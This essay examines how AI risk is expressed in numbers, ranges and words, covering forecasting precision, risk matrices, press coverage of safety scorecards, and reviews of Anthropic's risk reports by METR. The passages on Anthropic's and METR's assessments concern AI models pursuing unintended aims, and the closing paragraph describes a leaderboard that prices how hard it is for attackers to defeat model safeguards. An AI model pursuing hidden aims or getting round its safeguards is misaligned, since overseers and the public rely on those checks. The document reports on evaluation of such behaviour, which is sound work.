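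Under the last rule, the choice depends on whether a person considers the bets together. For the range of 10% to 80%, Bet A has a worst-case expected value of −$5, and Bet B has one of −$7.50. Someone who applies the rule to each bet separately refuses both. Someone who applies it once to the whole package takes both, because that gives a certain $5. Governments and foundations can review their decisions as a set, so they can avoid the practical danger in Elga's example. Whether a single person is irrational to refuse the second bet remains in dispute.

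The question has come up recently among people who try to do good over the very long run. Some use imprecise probabilities to argue that nobody knows enough about the distant effects of their actions for an impartial altruist to prefer any action over another. In an Effective Altruism Forum post that shares Elga's title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the poster dismisses this argument because he agrees with Elga. A commenter, Evan, replied that people can use ranges of probabilities and still act. Someone unsure whether economic growth or climate policy does more good might reject each alone but support a combination that looks better than doing nothing across the whole range. The poster answered that exact probabilities can also justify splitting money between causes, because extra money does less good as a cause's funding grows.

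Even if Elga is right, his conclusion does little to justify published estimates such as 0.38%. He says that two people with the same evidence may both be rational while holding different exact probabilities. His argument would require forecasters to have some exact number to act on, so that their decisions are consistent. It doesn't follow that other people can learn much about the world from that number.

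### Which digits could change a decision?

For someone who has to act, extra digits matter when they could move the estimate across the threshold at which a different action becomes better. If a measure costs C and would remove a share r of the risk of a loss L, it is worth paying for when:

probability of the loss > C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose a government is considering a security programme that would cut the chance of a $1 trillion AI disaster by a fifth. The true chance is 1%, but an adviser says 5%, as in the scoring example. At 1%, the programme is worth 0.01 × 0.2 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. At 5%, it appears to be worth $10 billion.

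| Cost of the programme | Threshold | Best choice at 1% | Choice on the adviser's 5% | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.5% | Fund | Fund | None |
| $4 billion | 2% | Don't fund | Fund | $2 billion |
| $20 billion | 10% | Don't fund | Don't fund | None |

The forecasting error is the same in every row, with a tiny Brier loss of 0.0016, but it costs money only in the second row. Small errors around a threshold also cost little. If the true chance were 1.9% and the adviser said 2.1%, the government would wrongly fund the $4 billion programme, but the expected waste would be only $0.2 billion.

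The same test works for a range. If the government's experts agree only that the chance is between 3% and 8%, the $4 billion programme is worth funding anywhere in that range, and nobody needs to settle the dispute between Joyce and Elga first. If the range runs from 0.5% to 5%, it includes the threshold. Better evidence could then change the decision, but adding a decimal place to the same guess could not improve the decision.

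Friedman and colleagues raise a good objection to rounding on these grounds. They concede that moving an estimate from 70% to 80% often doesn't change a decision. But officials make many decisions, some of them close to a threshold, and analysts can't always know in advance which ones. The same is true of a published AI forecast, whose readers may be weighing measures with very different costs. Forecasters should therefore keep the distinctions they have evidence for.

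The threshold is usually uncertain too. If experts think the $4 billion programme would remove somewhere between 10% and 40% of the risk, the threshold could be anywhere from 4% down to 1%. Refining the risk estimate from 2% to 2.3% would then do little to help the government decide, and a better estimate of how well the programme works would help more.

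## How do decision-makers read scores and probabilities?

Readers use a number to judge the person who gave it as well as to make a decision. The example of the security programme included only the second use, with officials comparing a probability with a threshold and acting on the result. Someone who hears "0.38%" may assume that careful work justifies the second decimal, and may assume the same about a scorecard's 2.66. Psychologists have tested how people respond to exact figures, mostly with students, paid online participants or samples of the public, though a few experiments involved military officers and government officials.

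### Digits as a sign of confidence

Daniel Oppenheimer, Ashley Angulo and Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez ran two experiments on how people react to exact numbers. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* (2013), 187 undergraduates read ten questions with answers that other people had supposedly given, some exact ("2,611 miles") and some round ("2,600 miles"). The students judged the people with exact answers to be more confident. In the other experiment, 163 paid participants guessed prices in a game like *The Price Is Right*, with audience suggestions such as $60 or $63. When they chose advisers for later rounds, they preferred people who had suggested exact prices.

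The Association for Psychological Science, in *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, warns that charlatans could use false precision to look like experts. Neither account gives the size of the effect, so the experiments are better evidence of its direction than of its importance.

Trusting exact figures is often reasonable. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed estimates that people made under uncertainty and found that the more exact ones tended to be more accurate. Precision helped indicate accuracy even beyond what people's own confidence ratings showed. But this depends on the person choosing how many digits to give. No reviewer chose the hundredths in Anthropic's 2.66, so a reader who takes them as a sign of care is mistaken.

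Zhang and Schwarz (2013) report that the exactness of a statement stops influencing people once they question the speaker's expertise, trustworthiness or willingness to cooperate. Someone who sees the Future of Life Institute as a campaign group might therefore ignore the decimals in its scores, while a reader who has never heard of it might take them at face value.

High confidence can make a forecaster seem less competent. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz whose obvious answers are wrong, to separate more reflective from less reflective people. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed fairly certain. If this applies to AI, Yampolskiy's 99% and LeCun's near-zero estimates would impress some readers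 and put off others.

Earlier research suggested that people find forecasters more credible when they use numbers instead of words. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, replicated this for low-probability forecasts that proved inaccurate. An expert who gave an event a 5% chance and then saw it happen would probably lose less credibility than one who had called it "very unlikely".

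### Words and numbers among officials

Some intelligence agencies avoid percentages because they expect readers to take the numbers too seriously. A 2007 US intelligence estimate said that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this worry on 407 national security officials at two US military colleges and 3,017 online participants. Most of the officials were serving officers, typically lieutenant colonels or colonels, and the rest were foreign officers and civilians from bodies such as the State Department.

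Participants read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local security forces. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the chances either in words or in percentages. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported going ahead and how strongly they supported waiting for more information. If percentages create an illusion of rigour, they should make people more willing to act and less interested in gathering more information.

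The results went the other way:

| Participants | Proposal | Change in support when chances were percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 199 officials | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.81 |
| 208 officials | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.92 |
| 208 officials | All proposals | −0.10 |
| 1,458 online participants | All proposals | −0.45 |

The −0.10 is too small to distinguish from zero, so the evidence that numbers make professionals more cautious comes mainly from the hostage rescue, where it is fairly strong. Among the 199 officials, percentages also raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. Both changes were about half a standard deviation, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect.

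This is good evidence against the illusion of rigour, but participants were warned in both versions of the hostage text that the analysts' judgements were subjective and rested on incomplete information. People who see a p(doom) figure in a headline often get no such warning.

### What "unlikely" means

Some of the officials' caution may have come from how the others read the words. Friedman and colleagues took their phrases from the US intelligence vocabulary with seven equal categories and converted each phrase to roughly the middle of its category, so "unlikely" became 35%. But most people mean something lower by "unlikely", and an older review by Mosteller and Youtz puts its typical meaning at 16%.

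| Chance in the hostage rescue | Phrase | Percentage shown | Typical meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the site | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| The rescue succeeds if they are there | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| Soldiers are wounded or killed | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| Civilians are wounded or killed | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |

Under the typical reading of the phrases, the mission had a 59% chance of success (0.69 × 0.85) and a 16% chance of harming civilians, compared with 52% and 35% under the stated percentages. People who saw the words may therefore have supported the rescue more because they thought it was safer. The worded version listed the seven phrases in order under the text, which may have corrected some readers' interpretations. If this explanation is right, people who saw percentages were less supportive because they better understood what the analysts meant, not because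 the percentages made them timid.

People don't necessarily interpret probability words according to their official definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) tested vocabularies based on evidence of how people interpret the terms. Readers understood these better than the official vocabularies of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence. But even a good vocabulary can't fit everyone, because people differ in how they interpret such words, according to the review of earlier research in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden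 and colleagues, 2020).

Many AI risk labels, such as NVIDIA's frequency ratings, have no official probability at all, so their readers have even less to go on.

### When officials make the estimates

When participants had to produce estimates themselves, those who used percentages scored worse than those who used phrases. Friedman and colleagues asked 208 of the officials and 1,561 online participants 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from the seven phrases. For a fair comparison, the researchers converted both kinds of answer to the same set of values before scoring them.

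The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, and among online participants the difference was 11%. The people using percentages were too sure of themselves. Officials' percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for phrases.

The size of the gap depends partly on what the phrases are taken to mean. It shrank to 6% for officials and 4% for online participants when the researchers used the typical meanings from Mosteller and Youtz. The gap also came mostly from the weakest estimators. Among people who scored better than the median, those using percentages did about as well as those using phrases. Friedman and colleagues suspect that trained analysts would have less trouble. In a later study of 1,894 national security officials, Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found that two minutes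 of training significantly improved their probability judgements.

Many of the AI researchers who answer surveys about catastrophe have probably had no training in putting beliefs into numbers, so some of their most extreme answers may reflect the difficulty of doing so. An official can't correct this kind of mistake by reading the survey results carefully, because it occurs when the researcher makes the estimate.

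### Does a range cost trust?

Organisations often leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make people distrust their figures. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants and a field experiment with 1,531 readers on the BBC News website. In one of the online experiments, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people. Some participants read only that, some also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and some read instead that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the average ratings across the three topics:

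| What people read | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal caveat | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range lowered trust in the number by 0.17 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The verbal caveat lowered it by 0.75, a large effect. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 participants. It found that a range might slightly lower trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

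People can react to a range in opposite ways, which an average may not show. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* covers studies in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

People also seem to notice the presence of a range more than its width. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the unemployment range, participants found the number about equally uncertain. They had nothing to compare the range with, and scorecard readers usually wouldn't either. Readers who saw a company's score printed as "2.5, range 2.0 to 3.0" would learn that it was uncertain, but perhaps not how uncertain.

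The ranges in these experiments were also narrow. The unemployment range extended about 5% either side of the estimate, compared with about 20% for a range of 2.0 to 3.0. The superforecasters' estimates of AI extinction were spread far more widely around their median. The experiments also tested present facts, while p(doom) is a forecast, and people are known to dislike uncertainty when making decisions about the future.

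Trust was the right thing to measure for official statistics, which mostly deserve it, but it is a less suitable goal for p(doom). If a verbal caveat makes people trust a 5% estimate less, they may judge its reliability more accurately.

### Reading a risk matrix

In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested 2,699 members of the British public in two experiments. They based their matrices on the UK's National Risk Register, where each likelihood category covers chances about five times higher than the one below. Participants answered 18 questions comparing flood risks, such as which of two risks had fallen more in likelihood.

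In the experiment with 1,426 people, those who saw a standard matrix got an average of 7.6 questions right, and those who read the same information in a short text got 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner did slightly but significantly better than those who read the text.

Changing the numbers on the axes helped much more. In the other experiment, 1,273 people saw categories numbered either 1 to 5 or 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The researchers told everyone that each level was five times greater than the one before, but people who saw the second set of numbers averaged 10.4 correct answers, compared with 7.6 for the others. The gap was about 0.7 standard deviations, and it remained after the researchers removed the questions that people could answer by reading the new labels.

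The labels matter because equal steps on a 1-to-5 scale can represent unequal changes in probability. Suppose flood defences move one town's risk from category 4 to category 3 and another's from category 3 to category 2. Both scores fall by one. But category 4 covers chances from 5% to 25%, category 3 from 1% to 5%, and category 2 from 0.2% to 1%. Using the middle of each range, the first town's chance of flooding falls by 12 percentage points and the second's by 2.4. Many people evidently treated the steps as equal even though they had just read that they weren't. Organisations make the same error when they multiply 1-to-5 scores.

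Professional readers might do better, but Sutherland and colleagues had too few participants with experience of matrices to tell. They cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary axes, but only 56% correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee skill with an unfamiliar scale.

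### From flood maps to p(doom)

None of these experiments used an AI safety grade or a probability of AI catastrophe, so applying their results to either is an inference. The safest inference is that readers will misjudge gaps between ordinal scores, because participants did so with risk matrices even after the researchers had explained the scale. Two decimals may also make a scorecard more persuasive, but this is less certain because Oppenheimer and his colleagues studied exact answers from individuals, whereas a scorecard comes from an institution and often shows a letter grade next to the score.

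It is even harder to predict how an official would react to "0.38%" instead of "very unlikely", because the chances of success and harm stated in the hostage text were mostly between 35% and 80%. Even if numbers do make officials more cautious, it isn't obvious what caution would mean for AI. If seeing the risk of disaster stated as 3% made people slower to act, a company would delay releasing a model, and a government would delay banning it.

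Researchers could run a direct, inexpensive experiment by showing officials the July 2026 results as letters, two-decimal scores or ranges, and asking which companies they would treat differently. If officials said Z.ai was safer than Alibaba Cloud because it scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87, that would show the effect of spurious precision.

### What journalists passed on

Most people probably hear about AI scorecards from the news. The Future of Life Institute lists Reuters, NBC News and the Los Angeles Times among the outlets that have featured its work. Coverage of its index varied a lot in detail. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) covered the December 2025 edition for Tech Brew and Fortune. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), an item from NPR's *Here & Now*, covered the July 2026 edition in a headline and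 one sentence of text, while Axios and eWeek reported on it at greater length.

| Outlet | How it gave the results | Qualifications it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Letters and changes in rank | Which companies ignored the survey, the panel's concerns about advanced AI, an objection from Mistral |
| eWeek | Letters, and scores to two decimals for the top three | Scores are averaged expert opinions and don't certify that a product is safe |
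| Kulp | Letters and the order of companies | Evidence came from public material and a survey that five of eight companies answered |
| Iowa Public Radio | No grades | None |

eWeek, the outlet that printed the decimals, also gave the clearest account of what they measure. It told business customers that a strong governance score doesn't show how a model will behave in a particular use, and advised them to ask suppliers for current test results. None of the four outlets reported that the institute appears to round grades down, or how far the reviewers disagreed, which the institute doesn't publish.

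Leaving out the decimals also caused problems. Kulp listed xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba "in order", although only 0.19 points separated the five. Axios reported that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth, but not that the companies around it had almost the same scores. A reader who saw scores of 1.17 and 0.98 could at least have guessed that the order was fragile. In these cases a bare ranking was more misleading than a table of scores, even though it was less precise.

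News coverage can also change what scores appear to mean. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explained that SaferAI's 100% meant that a company's measures "were implemented in an exemplary fashion", but SaferAI had rated only what companies wrote. Semafor also presented the ratings as a repeat of SaferAI's 2024 analysis and reported that Meta had "leapfrogged" Google DeepMind. SaferAI had narrowed its evidence between the two analyses, which may account for some of Meta's rise. The article included Google DeepMind's reply that the ratings left out some of its safety work, which was probably the most useful clue to the ratings' limits.

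### Claimed and demonstrated influence

The Future of Life Institute hopes that its grades will put pressure on companies. Showing that this works would require evidence that a company changed its behaviour and that it wouldn't have done so without the grade. Most of the available evidence shows, at most, that a company changed its behaviour.

The Transparency Index has the best case for having influenced companies, because they made new information public in the reports they wrote for its 2024 edition. Wan and colleagues add that companies developed internal processes for preparing these disclosures. The companies seem unlikely to have published the same reports at that moment without the index. But the effect on their general openness may have been short-lived, since scores fell in 2025.

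The claim about legislation is weaker. Wan and colleagues write that the 2023 index "was incorporated into" policy efforts such as the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress. They don't say which provisions came from the index. Legislators may have used its list of indicators, or wanted the same disclosures for their own reasons. A drafting document or a statement from someone who worked on either text would help show which happened.

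Wan and colleagues also suggest that big companies mainly try to avoid very low ranks and have little reason to aim for high ones. They note that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 table. Score changes since 2023 also fit this explanation. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025, while AI21 Labs climbed from 25 to 66.

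This pattern has other explanations. Companies with unusually high or low scores tend to move towards the average at the next measurement, even when nobody reacts to the ranking. The 2025 edition also used new indicators. AI21 Labs climbed well past the middle, perhaps because it sells mainly to businesses, which may ask for such information. Wan and colleagues found that companies focused on business customers were consistently more transparent. Their suggestion about low ranks is plausible, but nobody has tested it by, for example, asking the companies' staff how they decide what to disclose.

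The evidence for the Future of Life Institute's influence comes mostly from its own president, Max Tegmark. He told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half of the companies had answered it, after almost no interest at first. He had told Kulp that companies were taking the index more seriously, and cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress.

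Participation hasn't grown recently. Five of eight companies answered the survey for the December 2025 edition, and five of nine did for the July 2026 edition. Meta began to answer and xAI stopped. Meta's grade rose and xAI's fell. This could mean that companies that care about safety answer surveys, or that reviewers give more credit to companies that supply more evidence. Over the same period, the reviewers concluded that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Bad publicity evidently didn't prevent this, though the companies might have gone further without it.

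Ranking Digital Rights, an older scorecard that rates technology and telecoms companies on how they treat users' privacy and freedom of expression, may indicate how AI scorecards will be used over a longer period. Such a scorecard can help campaigners because journalists may be more willing to report a ranking with a published method than an activist's accusation. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024) also uses Ranking Digital Rights data when it coordinates investors' talks with 21 companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Tencent.

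Those talks show that people with some power over companies rely on the scores, but they don't show that the companies have changed. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025) reported that the largest platforms were stagnating on their main human rights commitments and in some cases retreating from transparency altogether. It was the first evaluation of those platforms in three years, so the retreat could mean either that rankings have little lasting effect or that companies relaxed while nobody was scoring them.

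## Should AI risk be reported in numbers, ranges or words?

Organizations that grade AI companies want them to put numbers on the risks they will accept, but the companies mostly use words. SaferAI gave every company it rated a low mark for how it defined its risk tolerance. Then, in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and told OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. A month later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described dangers as "low", "very unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

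Without a number, outsiders can't tell how much danger a company thinks is acceptable. But a company that has to give a number will give one even if it can't support it.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. It cites an aviation rule under which failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Nuclear regulators use similar figures, and the US benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is one accident in 10,000 years of operation.

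Nobody can test a plane for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the failure rate from parts they can test. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation depends on the systems being independent. If a maintenance error disables all three once in a million hours, the real risk is about a thousand times the limit of one failure in a billion hours.

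AI developers have no comparable failure rates to multiply. Stelling and colleagues still see two uses for a stated limit. It would let outsiders examine the level of risk a company accepts, which is otherwise only implicit in the safeguards it chooses. It would also make it obvious when a company relaxes its standards. Several companies instead measure their models' risk against what competitors' models already make possible, so their standards could all weaken together without any company breaking a rule.

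### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Numerical risk estimates can be badly wrong, as some were for the Space Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the Challenger in 1986. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and management gave the lowest. He pointed out that at one in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

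Feynman compared these figures with the record of earlier rockets, of which about one in 25 had failed. NASA officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was necessarily close to 1. Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The management figure seems to have described how safe the Shuttle needed to be.

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. If the chance of a loss had been one in 100 on each flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39%. At one in 100,000 per flight, it would have been less than one in a million.

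An AI company that estimates its own risk has a similar incentive to produce an estimate below its limit. But Feynman could challenge the managers' estimate only because they gave a number. If they had written "very low", he would first have had to ask them what they meant. He also had a record of about 2,900 rocket flights to compare the number with, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

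### Working back from a limit

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds (those based on what a model can do) but harder to evaluate reliably. As a compromise, they recommend that a company set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when it makes decisions.

Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. Its analysts estimate that a model with a certain score on a hacking test would add 0.5 points without safeguards. Before releasing any model with that score, the company then needs safeguards that remove at least 80% of the added risk. In day-to-day decisions, its staff look only at the test score and the safeguards.

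The result is also fragile. If the analysts could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the added risk without safeguards is between 0.1 and 2.5 points, and the company needs to remove between none and 96% of it. A margin of safety would mean planning for something near the upper end of that range. Stelling and colleagues want such margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

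Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk, but they don't have to use numbers. They may express the result as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and a label such as "moderate" can be enough. The code is stricter about the levels at which a company must act, which have to be measurable, and it expects companies to define them mainly by what a model can do.

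### What "low" covers

Anthropic's claims about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, show how words can leave a probability unclear. Anthropic says that severe, unnoticed misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, each based on a different line of evidence. It rates the problem "unlikely" in two of them and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

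The four claims could support very different conclusions, depending on how much their evidence overlaps. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. If the lines of evidence are independent, someone who began with no view either way should multiply the odds, which gives a combined probability of 1.8%. If all four draw on the same facts, the probability stays near 20%. The labels don't show how much the evidence overlaps.

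Anthropic also thinks it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from this kind of misalignment. The labels allow a wide range of totals:

| Meaning of "very unlikely" | Meaning of "somewhat likely" to prevent it | Highest resulting chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 70% | 0.06%, or about one in 1,700 |
| 2% | 60% | 0.8%, or one in 125 |
| 5% | 55% | 2.25%, or about one in 44 |

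These are upper limits because a misaligned model would also have to attempt something catastrophic. Someone could call any of them "low", but few people would board a plane with a one-in-44 chance of crashing.

Words can still show whether risk is rising or falling. Anthropic's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The change shows that the company is more worried, but not whether the risk doubled or grew tenfold. Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence could still support "very low", so the two labels overlap.

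### Agreeing with a word

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's risk reports, judging the size of a risk separately from the quality of the evidence for it. METR (2026) agreed in May that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported the claim. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

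The October review of the August report was similarly divided. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the company's internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions.

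Numbers would have shown whether METR and Anthropic agreed. Anthropic might mean one in 1,000 by "low" and METR one in 50, and readers could not tell the difference from the word alone. Later reviewers could also have compared the numbers with their own estimates.

A single number would have merged two judgements that METR kept separate. A reviewer who is confident that the risk is 1% would write 1%, and so would one who thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is almost zero and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The second reviewer has far more to gain from further investigation. A single number would also have left out METR's reason for agreeing, which was the model's limited ability. That reason matters because it would no longer hold for a more capable model.

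A number with a range and a sentence of explanation would have kept all of this. The sentence could have said that the estimate depended on the models' limited abilities and shouldn't be applied to their successors.

### Just under two

The strongest case for ranges comes from a dispute over how much Anthropic's AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said publicly in August that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have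 told readers more than "less than two".

The public statement was true of the central estimate, but it presented a near tie as a clear answer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

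According to Brinsa, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a composite of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficult the tasks were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Most of its team settled on "about twice" as fast, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

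The narrower interval is a little misleading because it looks like the full uncertainty but covers only the part that was easy to calculate. The wider range is less misleading, but it includes two, so a policy with a threshold of two needs a rule for cases where nobody can tell whether a company has reached it. A cautious rule would treat the threshold as crossed until the whole range was below two.

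Readers still have to take a range on trust if the evidence behind it is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. METR could share its overall conclusions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see where the gaps are but can't check whether 1.5 to 2.8 is the right range.

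### The July scorecard in tiers

Scorecards could use ranges too. The Future of Life Institute doesn't publish its reviewers' individual grades, so an outsider has to assume how much they disagreed. Suppose a different panel would typically have moved each company's score by 0.15, leaving aside harshness that applies to every company equally. That figure is between the 0.09 and 0.21 calculated for an invented panel of seven under two assumptions about how reviewers' errors carry over from one domain to another.

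The typical error in the gap between two companies is then 0.15 × √2, or 0.21. With only seven reviewers, a gap has to be about 2.4 times that, or 0.51, to be clear at the usual 95% level. The table starts a new tier wherever neighbouring scores differ by more than 0.51. A company's best possible rank is one more than the number of companies clearly ahead of it, and its worst is nine minus the number clearly behind it.

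| Company | Score | Published rank | Tier | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | Upper | 1–2 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | Upper | 1–3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | Upper | 2–3 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | Lower | 4–6 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | Lower | 4–8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 6 | Lower | 4–8 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 7 | Lower | 5–9 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | Lower | 5–9 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 9 | Lower | 7–9 |

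Of the 36 possible pairs of companies, 24 remain clearly different. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are clearly ahead of the other six, and Anthropic is clearly ahead of Google DeepMind. But Anthropic is no longer clearly ahead of OpenAI, nor is OpenAI clearly ahead of Google DeepMind. Anthropic leads in every domain except risk assessment, so new weights would put OpenAI ahead only if that domain counted for most of the total. A change of reviewers could more easily put OpenAI ahead.

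The result depends heavily on the assumed error:

| Typical error in a score | Smallest clear gap | Clearly different pairs | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.31 | 30 of 36 | 4 |
| 0.15 | 0.51 | 24 of 36 | 2 |
| 0.21 | 0.71 | 19 of 36 | 1 |

In the last row, all nine companies fall into a single tier because no two neighbours are far enough apart, although Anthropic and Mistral differ by 2.33 points. Tiers are easy to read, but their main weakness is that they can put clearly different companies together or, with another rule, separate two that are almost the same. Rank ranges avoid this. Even with the largest error, Anthropic's possible ranks are 1–3 and Mistral's are 5–9.

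Most of the trends fail the same test. The institute printed arrows beside five companies whose grades had changed since December, but only the falls of DeepSeek (0.55) and xAI (0.52) exceed 0.51, both narrowly. The threshold should arguably be higher for comparisons over time, since the panel changed.

These figures account only for the choice of reviewers, not for missing evidence, false survey answers from companies or disagreement over what belongs in the index. Even if all nine companies deserved the same score, one or two of the 36 comparisons between them would show an apparently clear gap by chance.

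### What a scorecard could publish

Publishing the reviewers' individual grades would help more than any new layout, because outsiders could use them to calculate intervals and rank ranges. The institute promises its reviewers confidentiality, and with seven named experts, a grade and a distinctive opinion might be enough to identify someone. To make that harder, it could shuffle the reviewers' labels separately in each domain. Readers would still see how much the panel disagreed about each company, but not whether one reviewer was harsh in every domain.

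A scorecard could also publish counts, such as "five of the six reviewers who graded governance put OpenAI above Google DeepMind". Counts don't require converting letter grades to points, which would assume that the steps between letters are equal.

Score intervals are more familiar than rank ranges and take up little room, as in "2.28, range 1.9 to 2.6". Experiments with official statistics suggest that adding a range reduces trust only slightly. But overlapping intervals are hard to compare, because two companies' scores may still be clearly different if the reviewers agreed about which company was better. A rank range is probably better for readers who only want to know which company is ahead.

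Data on individual indicators, such as Stelling and colleagues publish, lets readers check whether a score was right and lets a company find out what it lacks. But hardly anyone will read hundreds of entries, and a company can more easily tailor its documents to a detailed list. The Future of Life Institute couldn't publish indicator scores without changing its method, because its reviewers grade whole domains.

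If a scorecard's maker published a sensitivity analysis, readers would not have to do their own. The maker could report, for example, that a company came third under 80 of 100 reasonable sets of weights. But someone has to decide which weights are reasonable, and a maker who tries only small changes will find that the ranking hardly moves. People who dispute the index should therefore choose the alternative weights, or the maker should at least publish them.

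### The price of getting past a safeguard

Some measures need less of this apparatus because they have a natural unit. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks the safeguards of four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to defeat them reliably and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested all four under the same conditions.

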